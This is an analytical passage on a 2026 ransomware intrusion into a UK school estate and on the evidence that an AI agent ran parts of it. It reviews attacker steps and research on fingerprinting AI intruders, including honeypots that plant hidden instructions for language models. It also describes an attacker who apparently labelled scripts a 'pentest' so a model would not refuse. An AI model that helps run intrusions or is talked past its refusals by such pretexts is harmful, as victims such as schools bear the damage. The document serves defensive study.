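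The claim that the attack was the first of its kind softened over the summer. On 26 August, the notes to *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode with Clark and a Sysdig colleague, called it "one of the first documented cases" and mentioned that a threat actor had directed it. Sysdig's central finding, that an agent chose and ran most of the commands, has held up well because Clark published the code and timings behind it, but it still depends on Sysdig's own account. The victim remained anonymous, and the security company Brandefense (2026) cautioned in an 18 October update to its analysis that only one vendor had reported the attack and no government agency had confirmed it.

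## The attack on the school estate, 10 to 19 September 2026

As in the JadePuffer case, the victim is anonymous and the evidence comes from one security company. Bitdefender's Baciu describes the attacker's behaviour and the tools involved. Coker, who summarised the investigation in Infosecurity Magazine the next day, gives the most complete timeline.

### An unknown way in

Bitdefender could not determine how the attacker got into the network. The first activity it recorded, on Thursday 10 September, was the attacker taking passwords from the estate's backup system. An intruder normally needs extensive control of a backup server to do that, so the attacker had probably broken in earlier, perhaps by minutes or perhaps by weeks. The attacker was therefore in the network for at least the nine days from 10 to 19 September.

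Figures for the whole education sector suggest some likely ways the attackers got in. Sophos' *Identity-Based Attacks Are Responsible for 85% of Ransomware in Education* (2026) reports that criminals used techniques such as phishing, stolen passwords and password guessing in 85% of ransomware attacks on educational institutions, compared with 79% across all sectors. Malicious email was the most common technical cause. But roughly one attack in seven did not involve these techniques, and the category is so broad that knowing the school attack belonged to it would reveal little about how the attackers got in.

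It is not known how the affiliate got in, so it is also not known whether AI helped with the entry. The affiliate may have found the way in or bought it from an access broker. Bitdefender's evidence that a language model was used covers only what happened afterwards.

### 10 September: passwords from the backup system

The estate used Veeam, a backup product that the Akira and Fog groups had also targeted. A Windows service called the Data Protection API can encrypt the passwords stored on a backup server so that only a particular account or machine can decrypt them. This helps if someone steals a copy of the file that contains them, but much less if an intruder controls the server and can have Windows decrypt them. According to Coker, the attacker decrypted the passwords through this service. Baciu lists a published Veeam script among the attacker's tools, and the script presumably helped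 with this step.

The attacker probably gained the administrator credentials used in the next stage of the attack. It is unclear whether the server held passwords for all three of the estate's domains. After the attack, Bitdefender advised never keeping powerful credentials for several domains in one place, which suggests that the estate had done so. In the invented group of schools, this would mean that the shared backup server held the administrator passwords for Ash, Beech and Cedar.

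Stealing a password this way does not change it, so the real administrators could keep logging in without noticing anything. Enough evidence survived on the backup system for Bitdefender to work out that someone had read and decrypted the stored credentials.

### 12 and 13 September: commands from a distance

Over the weekend, the attacker tested connections to other computers from a machine where the "parent process" of the tests was SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. In Windows, a program's parent is the program that started it, and an endpoint agent can record both. When the technician at Ash tests a connection, the parent is usually the command window she typed into. A database program rarely has a reason to start such a test, so the trace was distinctive, and it suggests that the attacker was running commands through SQL Server.

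Coker does not identify the machine. Veeam can keep its own records in a SQL Server database, so the machine may have been the backup server, but schools also use SQL Server for other things.

The attacker then used stolen administrator credentials to send a series of commands to another machine through WMI. A person or a model read the output of each command and chose the next one. The attacker could therefore control the machine as an administrator without having to install a backdoor.

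The attacker used mostly legitimate, built-in tools. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, names the encryptor as the only exception. Baciu makes the same general statement but adds that the attacker brought in a handful of public tools, one of which resembled Impacket, a freely available toolkit that can run commands on Windows machines remotely.

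Bitdefender recovered the commands and the times between them, including a run of quick retries on the Sunday that became its main evidence that an AI model took part. It could not examine the machine the attacker worked from, so it could not see how the attacker chose the commands.

### 14 September: spare administrators and stolen files

On Monday the attacker ran Mimikatz, a well-known program that extracts passwords and other logon secrets from Windows. The attacker also created two new domain administrator accounts, each by a different method.

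These accounts would preserve the attacker's access if the estate reset the stolen passwords, and the second was a backup in case someone found the first. They were also easier to notice than the stolen accounts, because anyone who checked the directory could see a new administrator, whereas a stolen account looked the same as before. At least one of the new accounts still worked on Saturday, five days later.

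The attacker also copied 40 finance-related files with a standard Windows copying tool and sent them in web requests to a server the attacker controlled. The affiliate could then threaten to publish them. The theft was small compared with the 868 GB that another 3AM attacker took in early 2025, but leaking a few payroll or bank files can do more harm than leaking a large archive of teaching material. The summaries do not describe the files' contents beyond their connection with finance.

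The copying and the outgoing requests both left traces. Bitdefender also noted an unusual "registry-as-transport channel", meaning that the attacker used the Windows registry, a configuration database, to carry data. Coker mentions this channel immediately after describing the theft but does not say whether it carried the stolen files or something else, such as the results of commands.

The order of events is slightly uncertain. Coker puts the theft after the attacker created the accounts, apparently on the same day, and before the attacker linked the domains. In a German summary, *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, Ladner (2026) says that the attacker used a rogue administrator account to visit several domains and steal data. Ladner gives no dates for these steps and may have compressed them. Both versions could also be accurate, since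 an attacker with passwords for several domains could have visited them before linking them.

### 19 September: three domains joined

Coker's chronology has no events from 15 to 18 September. The attacker may have been waiting for the weekend, when fewer staff would be watching, or may have been active on machines where nothing recorded it.

On Saturday the attacker spent about three hours joining three separate Active Directory domains with two-way trusts and extending a backdoor account's access across the estate. According to Baciu, after building the trusts the attacker ran a series of diagnostic tests and restarted the Windows service that maintains the secure connection between domains. The tests and the restart suggest that at least one trust did not work at first. Baciu considers this stage the clearest example of work that suits a language model, but he labels that an interpretation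 and not a finding.

To see what the attacker stood to gain, suppose that in the three-school example an affiliate has created a spare administrator account at Ash and stolen an administrator's password for each of the other two schools. The affiliate can already do a lot of damage at Beech, but only with the Beech password, because Beech's directory has no record of the Ash account. If the technician resets that password on Friday, the affiliate loses access to Beech.

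The affiliate uses the stolen passwords to set up a trust between Ash and Beech. Beech now recognises accounts from Ash, but the spare Ash account still has no power there. The affiliate therefore uses the Beech password again to make that account an administrator at Beech, then does the same at Cedar, which gives the account control of all three schools.

Resetting every password at Beech would no longer keep the affiliate out, because Ash's domain controller checks the password of the Ash account. The technician would have to remove the trust, take away the account's rights at Beech or disable the account at Ash. She would first have to discover that the link existed.

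For this purpose, Beech and Cedar only need to trust Ash. A two-way trust also lets accounts from Beech and Cedar log on at Ash, which would help an affiliate who also held accounts in those two domains. The number of trusts in the real case is not clear from Coker's summary. Three domains need two trusts if they connect through one in the middle, or three if every pair is connected directly.

The attacker very probably had administrator credentials for all three domains by Saturday, because setting up a trust normally requires them on both sides. With those credentials, the attacker could have created a separate account in each domain and encrypted machines without any trusts. Joining the domains let the attacker use one account instead of three and made the access harder to cut off. Baciu's description of the trusts as the attacker's way of reaching other schools is fair, but it can suggest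 that the other domains were out of reach beforehand.

The new trusts were convenient for the attacker, but they were also another visible change, because a trust appears in the directories of both domains and organisations rarely create new ones. Blackpoint Cyber's 2025 profile of 3AM includes a Windows utility that lists an organisation's existing trusts. An attacker who finds suitable trusts can use them without adding any. In the school estate the attacker created new ones, presumably because any existing trusts did not connect the right domains.

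Schools have sometimes already connected their systems before an attack. Computing's *Ransomware attack hit 11 UK schools* describes an attack on an unnamed chain of academies in Shropshire that left some systems down for "many, many weeks". A local councillor said "enforced integration" of technology across the sites had made the attack worse. No technical account supports this claim, but the mechanism is plausible. In the September attack, the directories were separate until the intruder connected them.

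A group of schools can separate its networks as well as its directories. The Department for Education's *Active Learning Trust*, a case study of a group of schools that recovered from an attack, describes how staff installed firewalls between parts of the network and gave IT administrators' devices a secure network of their own. Barriers like these can stop one school's domain controller from communicating with another's, and a trust between two domains cannot work without that communication. The attacker on the school estate must therefore have found or opened a network path between the domains.

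### Encryption

With the domains joined, the attacker reached 50 machines from one unmanaged machine, according to Coker. The unmanaged machine may have been a forgotten computer like the one in Cedar's storeroom, or one the attacker had connected to the network.

The attacker then tried to remove the security software from machines on the estate. Coker mentions only attempts, so it is unclear how many succeeded.

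Ladner adds that the attacker deleted backups of the "system state", which hold the configuration that Windows needs to run and, on a domain controller, the directory itself. Without them, an administrator would find it harder to return the directory to its condition before the attacker added the accounts and trusts. It is unclear from Ladner's account whether the schools also lost backups of ordinary files.

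Finally, the attacker encrypted 37 machines. Hardly anyone would have mistaken this for a technician's work, but the attacker had already taken the finance files and deleted the system-state backups.

The 3AM attack of early 2025 also ended with an attempt to encrypt other computers from a machine without a security agent. Agents blocked nearly all of that attempt, according to Sophos, but the attacker on the school estate encrypted most of the machines they reached. The estate's agents may have been missing from those machines, been removed by the attacker, or been running but failed to stop the encryption.

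### Machines, networks and schools

The coverage consistently reports that the attacker encrypted 37 machines. Coker writes "decrypted" at one point, but this is clearly a slip, since the article opens by saying that the attacker encrypted 37. *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) uses "school systems" to mean computers, although the term can also mean groups of schools.

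The number of machines the attacker reached is less certain. Coker gives 50 and Ladner gives about 47 "affected" systems. Both were summarising Bitdefender's investigation the day after it appeared, so the counts are not independent. They may measure different things, since an attacker can connect to a machine without changing anything on it, but this is a guess. The attacker encrypted 74% of the machines reached on Coker's figure, or about 79% on Ladner's, leaving between ten and thirteen unencrypted. The share of the whole estate that was encrypted can't be calculated without knowing how many computers it had.

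The "three networks" in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) appear to be the three domains. Ofonagoro and Ladner both refer to a single school, while Woollacott's headline refers to "attacks on schools", which could suggest separate incidents. Baciu's wording probably contributed to the confusion. He writes in his title that 3AM hit "European Schools". In his text, he writes in one place that the affiliate breached "a school in the UK" and in another that it breached a school estate and then reached other schools.

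The details best fit a single attack on one estate with several schools and three domains. The number of schools affected is still unknown. Three domains need not mean three schools, because one directory can serve several schools.

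## The evidence that a language model took part

Bitdefender inferred that a language model took part in the school attack from the attacker's commands and the times between them, but never saw a model at work. Baciu relies mainly on a run of quick retries on Sunday 13 September and on some odd features of the commands and scripts. This evidence makes it likely that a model wrote some of what the attacker ran, but it is weaker evidence that a program ran those commands without a person's help.

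### Three classes of AI attack

Bitdefender's classes depend on whether a model wrote the malware (AI-generated), helped people build their tools (AI-assisted) or ran the intrusion itself (AI-operated).

The company's example of an AI-generated attack comes from *APT36*, a March 2026 paper by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues about a Pakistani hacking group that mainly targets the Indian government. The group used models to write what Bitdefender calls "vibeware", malware produced in bulk and with little care. New variants appeared daily, often in rare programming languages that security products handle less well. Bitdefender considered the evidence of AI conclusive because the files contained metadata from code editors with built-in AI and the programs' messages were full of emojis. The malware was of poor quality. One program for stealing browser passwords had a placeholder where the address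 of the attackers' server belonged, so it could not send the passwords anywhere. People still did the hacking by hand, and Schipor and colleagues cite a typing error in one of the attackers' commands as proof.

Bitdefender's example of an AI-assisted attack is an espionage campaign against governments in Central Asia. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) describes seven families of remote access tools, which are programs for controlling a victim's computer. Skilled engineers had evidently built the tools, but a few leftovers suggested that they had used a model. One finished program still contained its test functions, and another had an encryption key setting that read "change_this_key". Zugec thought none of this conclusive and had medium confidence that AI was involved. The clearest sign of AI was a phishing document that a model had obviously produced.

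In both campaigns Bitdefender had custom malware to analyse. The school attacker mostly used tools already on the estate's machines, which left much less code to examine, and Baciu asked who or what was choosing the commands. Baciu calls the attack a hybrid because some stretches looked like a person at a keyboard and others looked like an agentic loop. Supporting that description requires evidence of both a person and a model, and a way to distinguish their work.

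### The gaps between commands

Baciu's main example is a sequence of four commands. The attacker sent a PowerShell command, repeated it, sent it again with one instruction changed, then abandoned PowerShell and rewrote the command for wmic, an older command-line tool for WMI.

| Time since the start | What the attacker sent | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A PowerShell command | |
| 41 seconds | The same command, unchanged | 41 seconds |
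| 90 seconds | The same command with one call changed | 49 seconds |
| 137 seconds | A complete rewrite for wmic | 47 seconds |

The rewrite took no longer than the small change before it. Baciu found the same pattern across nine retries, which came 40 to 101 seconds apart regardless of how much the attacker had changed. Coker takes these nine to be in addition to the three in the table, although Baciu's wording could include those three.

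Suppose someone types 200 characters a minute, and the small change needs 20 characters and the rewrite 200. The change would take 6 seconds to type and the rewrite 60, so if everything else took equally long, the gap before the rewrite should be 54 seconds longer than the gap before the change. The actual gap before the rewrite was 2 seconds shorter than the gap before the change.

This is evidence against the attacker having typed each new command after seeing the last one fail. It is not evidence against pasting, because someone with a wmic version saved in a file could paste it in a second or two, whatever its length. The result also depends on the invented command lengths. A complete rewrite can be short, and the same typist could enter about 157 characters in 47 seconds if they started at once and did not stop to read the error.

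Typing explains little of the 41 seconds before the unchanged command, because repeating a command takes only a keystroke or two. Most of that time must have gone on something else, such as waiting for the previous attempt to fail or reading its output. If similar waits filled most of the other gaps, the delays mostly reflect the speed of the remote connection and the machine at the other end. A person could also have drafted the next command during each wait without lengthening the gap.

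Nine retries is also a very small sample. The correlation between the size of a change and the delay before it would have to exceed about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Someone whose bigger edits took only moderately longer could easily produce nine retries with no visible pattern.

Baciu contrasts the retries with slower work on the same day. Before the retries began, simpler commands came two to sixteen minutes apart, and the attacker generally took minutes to move to a new task. Baciu thinks the difference looks like a person choosing each step and a model handling the retries. This reading is reasonable, but people also retry a failed command faster than they decide what to do next, and an agent could leave long gaps if a command ran slowly or its operator had told it to wait.

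The retries were not especially fast for a machine, either. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) found that hacking agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, and they regarded gaps of more than 10 seconds as more typical of a person. By that standard, all nine retries would look human. The standard is probably too strict for this case, because many newer models reason at length before they act, and the school attacker's commands and results had to travel through WMI. The JadePuffer agent needed 31 seconds to correct a failed login, and Trend Micro remarked that a person could have done everything that agent did. Ladner therefore overstates the evidence in writing that only agents could have read errors and changed settings as fast as the school attacker did.

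### What the commands and scripts contained

Baciu lists four features of the attacker's commands and scripts as signs of a language model. The most specific is that the attacker tried to reach the web interface of Veeam, the estate's backup software, through a port (a numbered channel on which a program accepts connections) and a login method that do not match Veeam's documentation. Without the documentation to refer to, models often produce commands that look right but have such details wrong. Someone copying from the correct page of the manual would be unlikely to make this mistake.

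People also work from memory, old forum posts or manuals for other versions. It would help to know whether any version of Veeam, or a related product, uses this combination of port and login method. If one does, a person with the wrong instructions could have made the same mistake. If none does, a model becomes a better explanation, although a person might also have guessed.

The other three features are confirmation files, labelled output and numbered revisions of the same script. The attacker's scripts produced the labels and the confirmation files, which were presumably meant to show that a step had finished. The attacker kept the numbered revisions. Models often write scripts this way without being asked, and these features suit an agentic loop. The model has only the text returned to it, so labels help it match each result to a command.

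A person sending commands to a remote machine has much the same difficulty. The technician at Ash cannot see the screen of a computer she controls through WMI, so she might well have her script label its results or leave a file when it finishes. She might also number her scripts so she can go back to the one that worked.

How strongly these habits suggest a model depends on how often human intruders share them, and there seems to be no published count. Suppose, for illustration, that each habit appears in 80% of intrusions run by a model and 20% of those run by a person. Finding one habit would then multiply the odds that a model ran the intrusion by four. If the habits were independent, finding all three would multiply the odds by 64. But someone methodical enough to number scripts probably labels output too, in which case finding all three is only slightly stronger evidence than finding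 one.

Bitdefender was more cautious about similar clues in August. Zugec would not go beyond medium confidence, although an unfinished key setting in otherwise professional malware is at least as suspicious as a numbered script. The editor metadata in the APT36 files was better evidence than either, because it came from the software the developers had used. The typing error in that case suggests a check for the school attack too. Language models rarely mistype a command, so errors in the slow commands and none in the quick retries would support Baciu's division between a person and a model.

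The attacker could have asked a chatbot for the script days earlier and run it by hand, which would make the attack AI-assisted. Even certainty that a model wrote the script would therefore not show that a model was operating the attack. To show that, Bitdefender needs evidence that the model was responding to results as they came in, and it relies mostly on the timing.

### Five explanations

At least five explanations are possible. The attacker may have typed each command, pasted commands from a prepared collection, used an ordinary script that retries after a failure, passed text back and forth with a chatbot, or run an agentic loop. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each one fits the evidence.

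| Explanation | Rewrite as quick as a small change | Gaps of 40 to 101 seconds | Wrong port and login method | Numbered revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by hand | Poor, unless drafted during the wait | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Prepared commands | Good | Good | Poor, if already tested | Fair |
| Ordinary retry script | Good | Fair, if the connection was slow | Fair | Poor |
| Pasting to and from a chatbot | Good | Good | Good | Good |
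| Agentic loop | Good | Fair to good | Good | Good |

Typing may well account for the slower commands, but it is the least convincing explanation for the rewrite. Prepared commands are a more convincing one. Ransomware crews have long used written manuals, such as the Conti manual that leaked in 2021, and an experienced affiliate could easily keep PowerShell and wmic versions of the same command. But a command that had worked elsewhere should not have used the wrong port. Prepared commands would also tend to reappear in other attacks, where investigators could look for them.

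An ordinary script could repeat a failed command and then try a list of alternatives, which can look identical to an agent's behaviour from the victim's side. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of employees who use AI agents without permission, demonstrates this by pairing an agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary script that used the same shell and made the same pattern of connections. Detection rules based only on behaviour either flagged both or missed both. A detector could tell them apart by checking whether the program was connecting to a language model service. In the school attack, any such connection may have started from the attacker's own machine, which Bitdefender could not inspect.

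The numbered revisions are the best evidence against a simple retry script. They suggest that someone or something was rewriting scripts in response to problems, which a fixed script cannot do. A slow remote channel cannot explain the revisions either, because it only delays commands. But it could have lengthened the gaps under any of the five explanations and hidden differences in how long the attacker took to compose each command.

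Everything Baciu describes fits a person pasting to and from a chatbot. Forty seconds is enough to copy in an error message, wait for a new command and paste it back, and a person could do this nine times without tiring. Pasting also explains why the length of a change made so little difference, since a long command can be pasted as quickly as a short one.

An agentic loop fits the evidence about as well. The unchanged repeat is consistent with the behaviour of an experimental agent in *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of remote access tools driven by small language models. The agent's execution logs clearly showed it running different sequences of commands each time but returning to the same families of commands and getting stuck in dead ends. The researchers never deployed the tool or tested it against a security product, so their logs may be cleaner than those from a real network.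 People also rerun failed commands in the hope that they will work.

The most plausible conclusion is that a language model wrote at least some of the retries during the attack. It is much less certain whether a program or a person passed the text between the model and the school's machines. If a person did, a human ran every command, and the attack was closer to AI-assisted than AI-operated. Baciu's title calls the attack "Part Human, Part Agentic Loop", which is more definite than the evidence allows. "Hybrid" is easier to defend if it means only that a person and a model shared the work.

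### Bitdefender's stated limits

Baciu acknowledges much of this uncertainty. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or tell whether the model ran locally or on a remote service. It also could not rule out that a person was copying instructions and results between the model and the victim's network.

Baciu's argument is most speculative about the joining of the three domains on 19 September. Baciu suggests, only as an interpretation, that a model suits such work because the way to fix a problem is to read the error and try again.

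Coker's summary makes the interpretation sound firmer. It reports that the researchers called this stage the clearest example of the hybrid approach, and it says a human read the errors, whereas Baciu does not specify who read them at this point. The difference is small, but it could lead a reader to think Bitdefender had established who did what.

This work would suit a person with a checklist as well as a model. A technician whose new trust did not work would probably run diagnostic tests and restart the service behind the connection, as the attacker did. The stage took about three hours, which is not unusually fast for an experienced administrator linking three domains. The trusts helped the attacker a great deal, but by themselves they add little to the evidence that a model took part. The gaps between commands on that Saturday would be more useful evidence, especially if the attacker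 made enough mistakes to leave a longer series of retries.

### Research on recognising AI intruders

Other researchers have tried to recognise AI agents from the traces they leave, and have been better at telling one agent from another than at telling agents from people.

Reworr and Volkov attempted the second task by putting decoy servers, known as honeypots, on the public internet and hiding instructions to language models in the text the servers returned. An ordinary bot would ignore the instructions, but an AI agent might follow them. A person might also follow them, so Reworr and Volkov used reply speed to tell people from agents. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight possible AI agents.

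One visitor to the decoys resembled the school attacker. It followed the hidden instructions, which suggested that it was a language model, but it often left more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person, but accepted that it might have been a slow agent. They could not check, because they did not know who was behind any of the attacks, so their study gives a timing threshold without a measured error rate.

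Later studies report accuracy figures for an easier problem. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker is an AI agent and tries to identify its model. Its decoy services hand over fake credentials only after the attacker does something that could help identify the model. One decoy asks for the model's name and then for a written record of a planned change to a system. Across 15 models, the method identified the right one in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected both a model name and written text.

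Most of that success came from agents giving their names. When the researchers used writing style alone, accuracy fell to between 36% and 54%, depending on the decoy and the test, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In a separate test they told six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92% of runs. Writing style then identified the models far more reliably than the names did, but these agents had written whole paragraphs for the decoys. The school attacker left commands and scripts, and no decoy had asked for prose.

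Pasquini and colleagues also describe an earlier system, Trace, which is closer to the school case because it works from shell commands. It identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it chose among only seven models, all attacking in the same scenario. It also had to pick one of them, so a system of that kind would name a model even if a person had typed the commands.

The timing of a model's actions can help identify it when conditions stay the same. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded 14 models using websites and tried to identify each from its actions and pauses. The timing of actions was the most useful information. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, was 96% for the most recognisable model. The hardest model to recognise scored 45% on one of the shopping tasks.

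When the researchers changed the harness, the software that connects a model to the browser, a classifier trained on the old harness did little better than chance. This is a problem for any general rule about how quickly agents act, because the time between two commands depends on the model, the harness and the connection. Bitdefender did not know which model or harness the attacker used, if any. Lugoloobi and colleagues also started from sessions they knew came from agents. Websites can often detect bots from mouse movements and similar details, which a log of Windows commands does not contain.

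An attacker can also disguise the timing. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays made models much harder to identify, although a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of its accuracy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with three experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. All three doubted that timing could be the main evidence, since attackers have randomised their delays for years and an AI system could keep to human working hours. Their objection applies mostly to cases where investigators mistake an agent for a person, and it does not explain why a person attacking a school's network would look like an agent.

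None of these studies reports how often an investigator would mistake a human intruder for an AI agent, which is the figure most needed to assess Bitdefender's claim. Even a fairly good test could mislead if agents are rare. If agents ran 50 of 1,000 intrusions, a test that catches 90% of agents but wrongly flags 5% of people would flag 45 intrusions correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

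### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would come from the attacker's side. Pasquini and colleagues cite a case in which Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, identified the model and the harness from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Similar files from the school attacker would show whether a program had been passing commands to and from a model. If the attacker used a commercial AI service, the provider's records might also show this, as Anthropic's did in the extortion case of August 2025.

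Without such records, researchers could make the missing comparison by having different groups attack copies of a small school network, with the same faults, through the same remote channel. The groups would be people typing their own commands, people using prepared commands, people consulting a chatbot, ordinary scripts and AI agents. For each retry, the researchers would record the delay and the amount of text that changed. Hundreds of retries from each group would give a far better idea of the normal range than nine from one attacker. Analysts would then try to classify each log without knowing which group had produced it, which would show how often they mistook a person for an agent.

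Such logs might also show patterns that a person is less likely to produce by accident. Some harnesses in the study by Pasquini and colleagues could run several commands at once, and some cut off a slow command after a fixed time. Overlapping commands, or a series of commands that all stopped at the same time limit, would suggest that a program ran them, but that program could be an ordinary script. The investigator would still need the content of the commands to tell whether they came from a script or a language model.

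Bitdefender could start more easily with its own archive. Its study of about 700,000 incidents examined chains of commands, so the company has handled roughly the right kind of data. Intrusions from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would make a good control group because agents capable of this work did not yet exist. Bitdefender could check how often the intruders in those cases numbered their scripts, labelled their output and rewrote failed commands in under a minute. If they often did, the school attacker's behaviour would no longer look unusual, but Baciu's argument would be much stronger if they almost never did.

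## The "hybrid AI" warning of November 2026 and how it was reported

Bitdefender wrote in its investigation, "We can expect hybrid attacks like this one to become more common in 2027", a forecast that Coker quotes. The company argued that the school attack had shown that the hybrid approach works, and judged that having a person set the goals while a model does the mechanical work makes economic sense for attackers. It called the attack "the first case of this kind that we have documented in Europe".

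That claim covers only Bitdefender's own cases, and at least one other company has seen similar signs. *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain*, by the security company Northwave, describes an attacker who left behind many scripts tailored to the victim, which contained its computer names and even passwords. Northwave thought the scripts' style and output looked machine-generated. Comments in several of them mentioned a "pentest", an authorised attack that tests an organisation's defences. The attacker may have told a model that the work was authorised so that it would not refuse.

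The forecast is modest and would be hard to prove wrong. Bitdefender had documented one hybrid attack in Europe, so two in 2027 would count as an increase. Its analysts also now know to look for quick retries and numbered scripts. If the company investigated 200 attacks each year and 10 were hybrids, but its analysts recognised one in 2026 and five in 2027, the count would rise fivefold even though the number of hybrid attacks had not changed. A fair test would apply the same criteria to every case from both years.

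### What a model saves an affiliate

The economic argument starts from affiliates being paid by results. Some of the work between entry and encryption needs judgement, such as deciding which files to steal. Much of the rest, such as getting a domain trust to work, consists of reading an error, changing a setting and trying again. If a model can do that part cheaply, the affiliate can attack more victims or put less effort into each. Other affiliates can easily copy the arrangement because, in Bitdefender's words, nothing in it "needed skill or spend that these attackers did not already have".

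AI may have saved little labour in this attack, though labour is the most obvious saving. The nine quick retries came 40 to 101 seconds apart, so they took between 6 and 15 minutes in total. Joining the domains took about three hours. Even if a model did all of that work, it saved one person less than half a day in an intrusion that lasted at least nine days, and less still if that person had to supervise it.

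The time saved matters more to someone who runs many attacks. An affiliate who worked 120 hours a month and spent 30 hours on each attack would have time for four. If a model took over ten of those 30 hours, the affiliate would have time for six. But each extra attack would still require access to another network, which brokers sell for thousands of dollars, and would earn nothing unless the victim paid.

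There is little sign that a model made the school attack quicker overall. The 3AM attacker whom Sophos investigated in early 2025 also took nine days to reach the encryption stage, and Sophos reported no help from a model. In the school case, Coker's timeline has no entries from 15 to 18 September, so the speed of typing commands probably did not hold the attacker back.

Some commentators expect a larger reduction in the expertise attackers need. *JADEPUFFER the emergence of agentic AI in ransomware operations*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that sophisticated ransomware attacks have needed skilled people to navigate complex networks and fix what goes wrong, and that automating this work could fundamentally change the economics of cybercrime. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), which reports NCC Group's analysis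 of JadePuffer, suggests that an agent able to correct its own mistakes could reduce the need for constant supervision by a skilled hacker.

Bitdefender makes a narrower argument because it believes the school attackers already had the skill they needed. If so, the case may show that a model can save a competent crew some work, but it does not show that a model can make a novice competent. JadePuffer is better evidence of the latter, although a person chose the victim and apparently supplied the most valuable password.

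Attackers may not have to pay much for the model itself. ZeroFox describes agents that run on stolen or rented access to commercial AI models, which someone else may be paying for.

### What the affiliate gives up

Ladner describes the retries as "loud" and easy to detect because they produce so much conspicuous activity. A burst of nearly identical failed commands is easier to spot than one command that works, but this only helps a victim who has someone watching for it. Six days passed between the retries and the encryption, and nobody stopped the attacker in that time.

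Factual mistakes are another drawback. The wrong port and login method probably caused one failed connection for the school attacker, and later gave Bitdefender a clue. JadePuffer's mistakes were more serious, because the agent never saved the encryption key, so its operator may have had nothing to sell.

These cases suggest a sensible way to divide the work between a person and a model. A domain trust that fails produces an error, so a model can keep trying, losing only a few minutes. A wrong payment address in a ransom note produces no error, so an affiliate would have reason to check it personally and leave the trust to the model. This is probably the best economic argument for a hybrid attack over a fully automated one, and it will weaken if models stop making such mistakes.

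Models can also do work that nobody needs. Northwave wondered why an attacker interested in money would build so many custom scripts after reaching the objective by other means. If a model wrote them, the attacker may have built them because it took almost no effort. But details in the scripts helped Northwave work out the extent and timing of the intrusion. Using a commercial AI service also leaves evidence with the provider.

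On balance, the division of labour makes economic sense, although the saving is uncertain and may be small for a single attack. Bitdefender's statement that the approach "works" is harder to assess. The attack succeeded, but someone with the same stolen passwords might have succeeded without a model. Security companies also tend to investigate attacks that got far enough to do damage, so they may never hear of hybrid attempts that failed early.

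### Old methods at a lower price

Baciu concludes from the case that an attack using AI does not have to be novel or creative to work. He cites a September 2026 article in The Hacker News as support, but it may not be independent, since the site also publishes articles by security companies, including Bitdefender's account of its 2025 study.

Government figures support the point better. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 used known flaws, stolen credentials or social engineering (tricking people into helping). At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote access service. While these methods work, attackers have little reason to pay for new ones but good reason to make the existing ones cheaper.

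Those figures mostly describe how attackers get in, whereas Bitdefender's evidence of AI starts after entry. The same reasoning still applies, because the school attacker used stolen passwords, built-in Windows tools and new administrator accounts, all of which would have been familiar to an investigator five years earlier.

### Official forecasts

The NCSC had been making forecasts about AI since January 2024, when it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. That forecast is difficult to check. Symantec and Carbon Black's ransomware figures show a tiny rise in 2025 if theft-only attacks are excluded and a large one if they are included. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and ransomware is only one kind of cyber attack.

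In May 2025 the NCSC extended its forecast to 2027. It expected AI to make "elements" of intrusions more effective and efficient, and attacks to become more frequent and intense as a result. That wording fits a hybrid attack well, since AI carries out only part of one. In its press release, the NCSC also predicted a growing divide between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fell behind. Schools with hardly any security staff are clearly at risk of falling behind.

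The NCSC published its next annual review on 3 November 2026, the same day as Bitdefender's investigation. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, planned to warn of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. His reasoning was close to Baciu's: AI could find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale, though it had not invented new ways to attack. In the review's chapter on the subject, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

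In the review's most quoted forecast, the NCSC considered it "highly likely" that, by 2028, attackers would have used AI-powered malware to try to hold some critical national infrastructure to ransom. On the scale that UK intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%. One such attack would be enough to fulfil the forecast. An attack just like the one on the schools would not count, because the UK does not class schools as critical national infrastructure and the attacker brought in hardly any malware apart from the encryptor.

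The NCSC's forecasts support the general direction of Bitdefender's warning, but they contain no estimate of how common hybrid attacks will be. They are also only partly independent of companies like Bitdefender. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's projection to 2028, says the agency's assessments combine classified intelligence with academic work, public sources and "industry knowledge".

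However, the review predicts that defenders will keep the "structural advantage" if they invest in using it, because they control their own networks and can decide what behaviour is acceptable on them.

### What models can do and what criminals do

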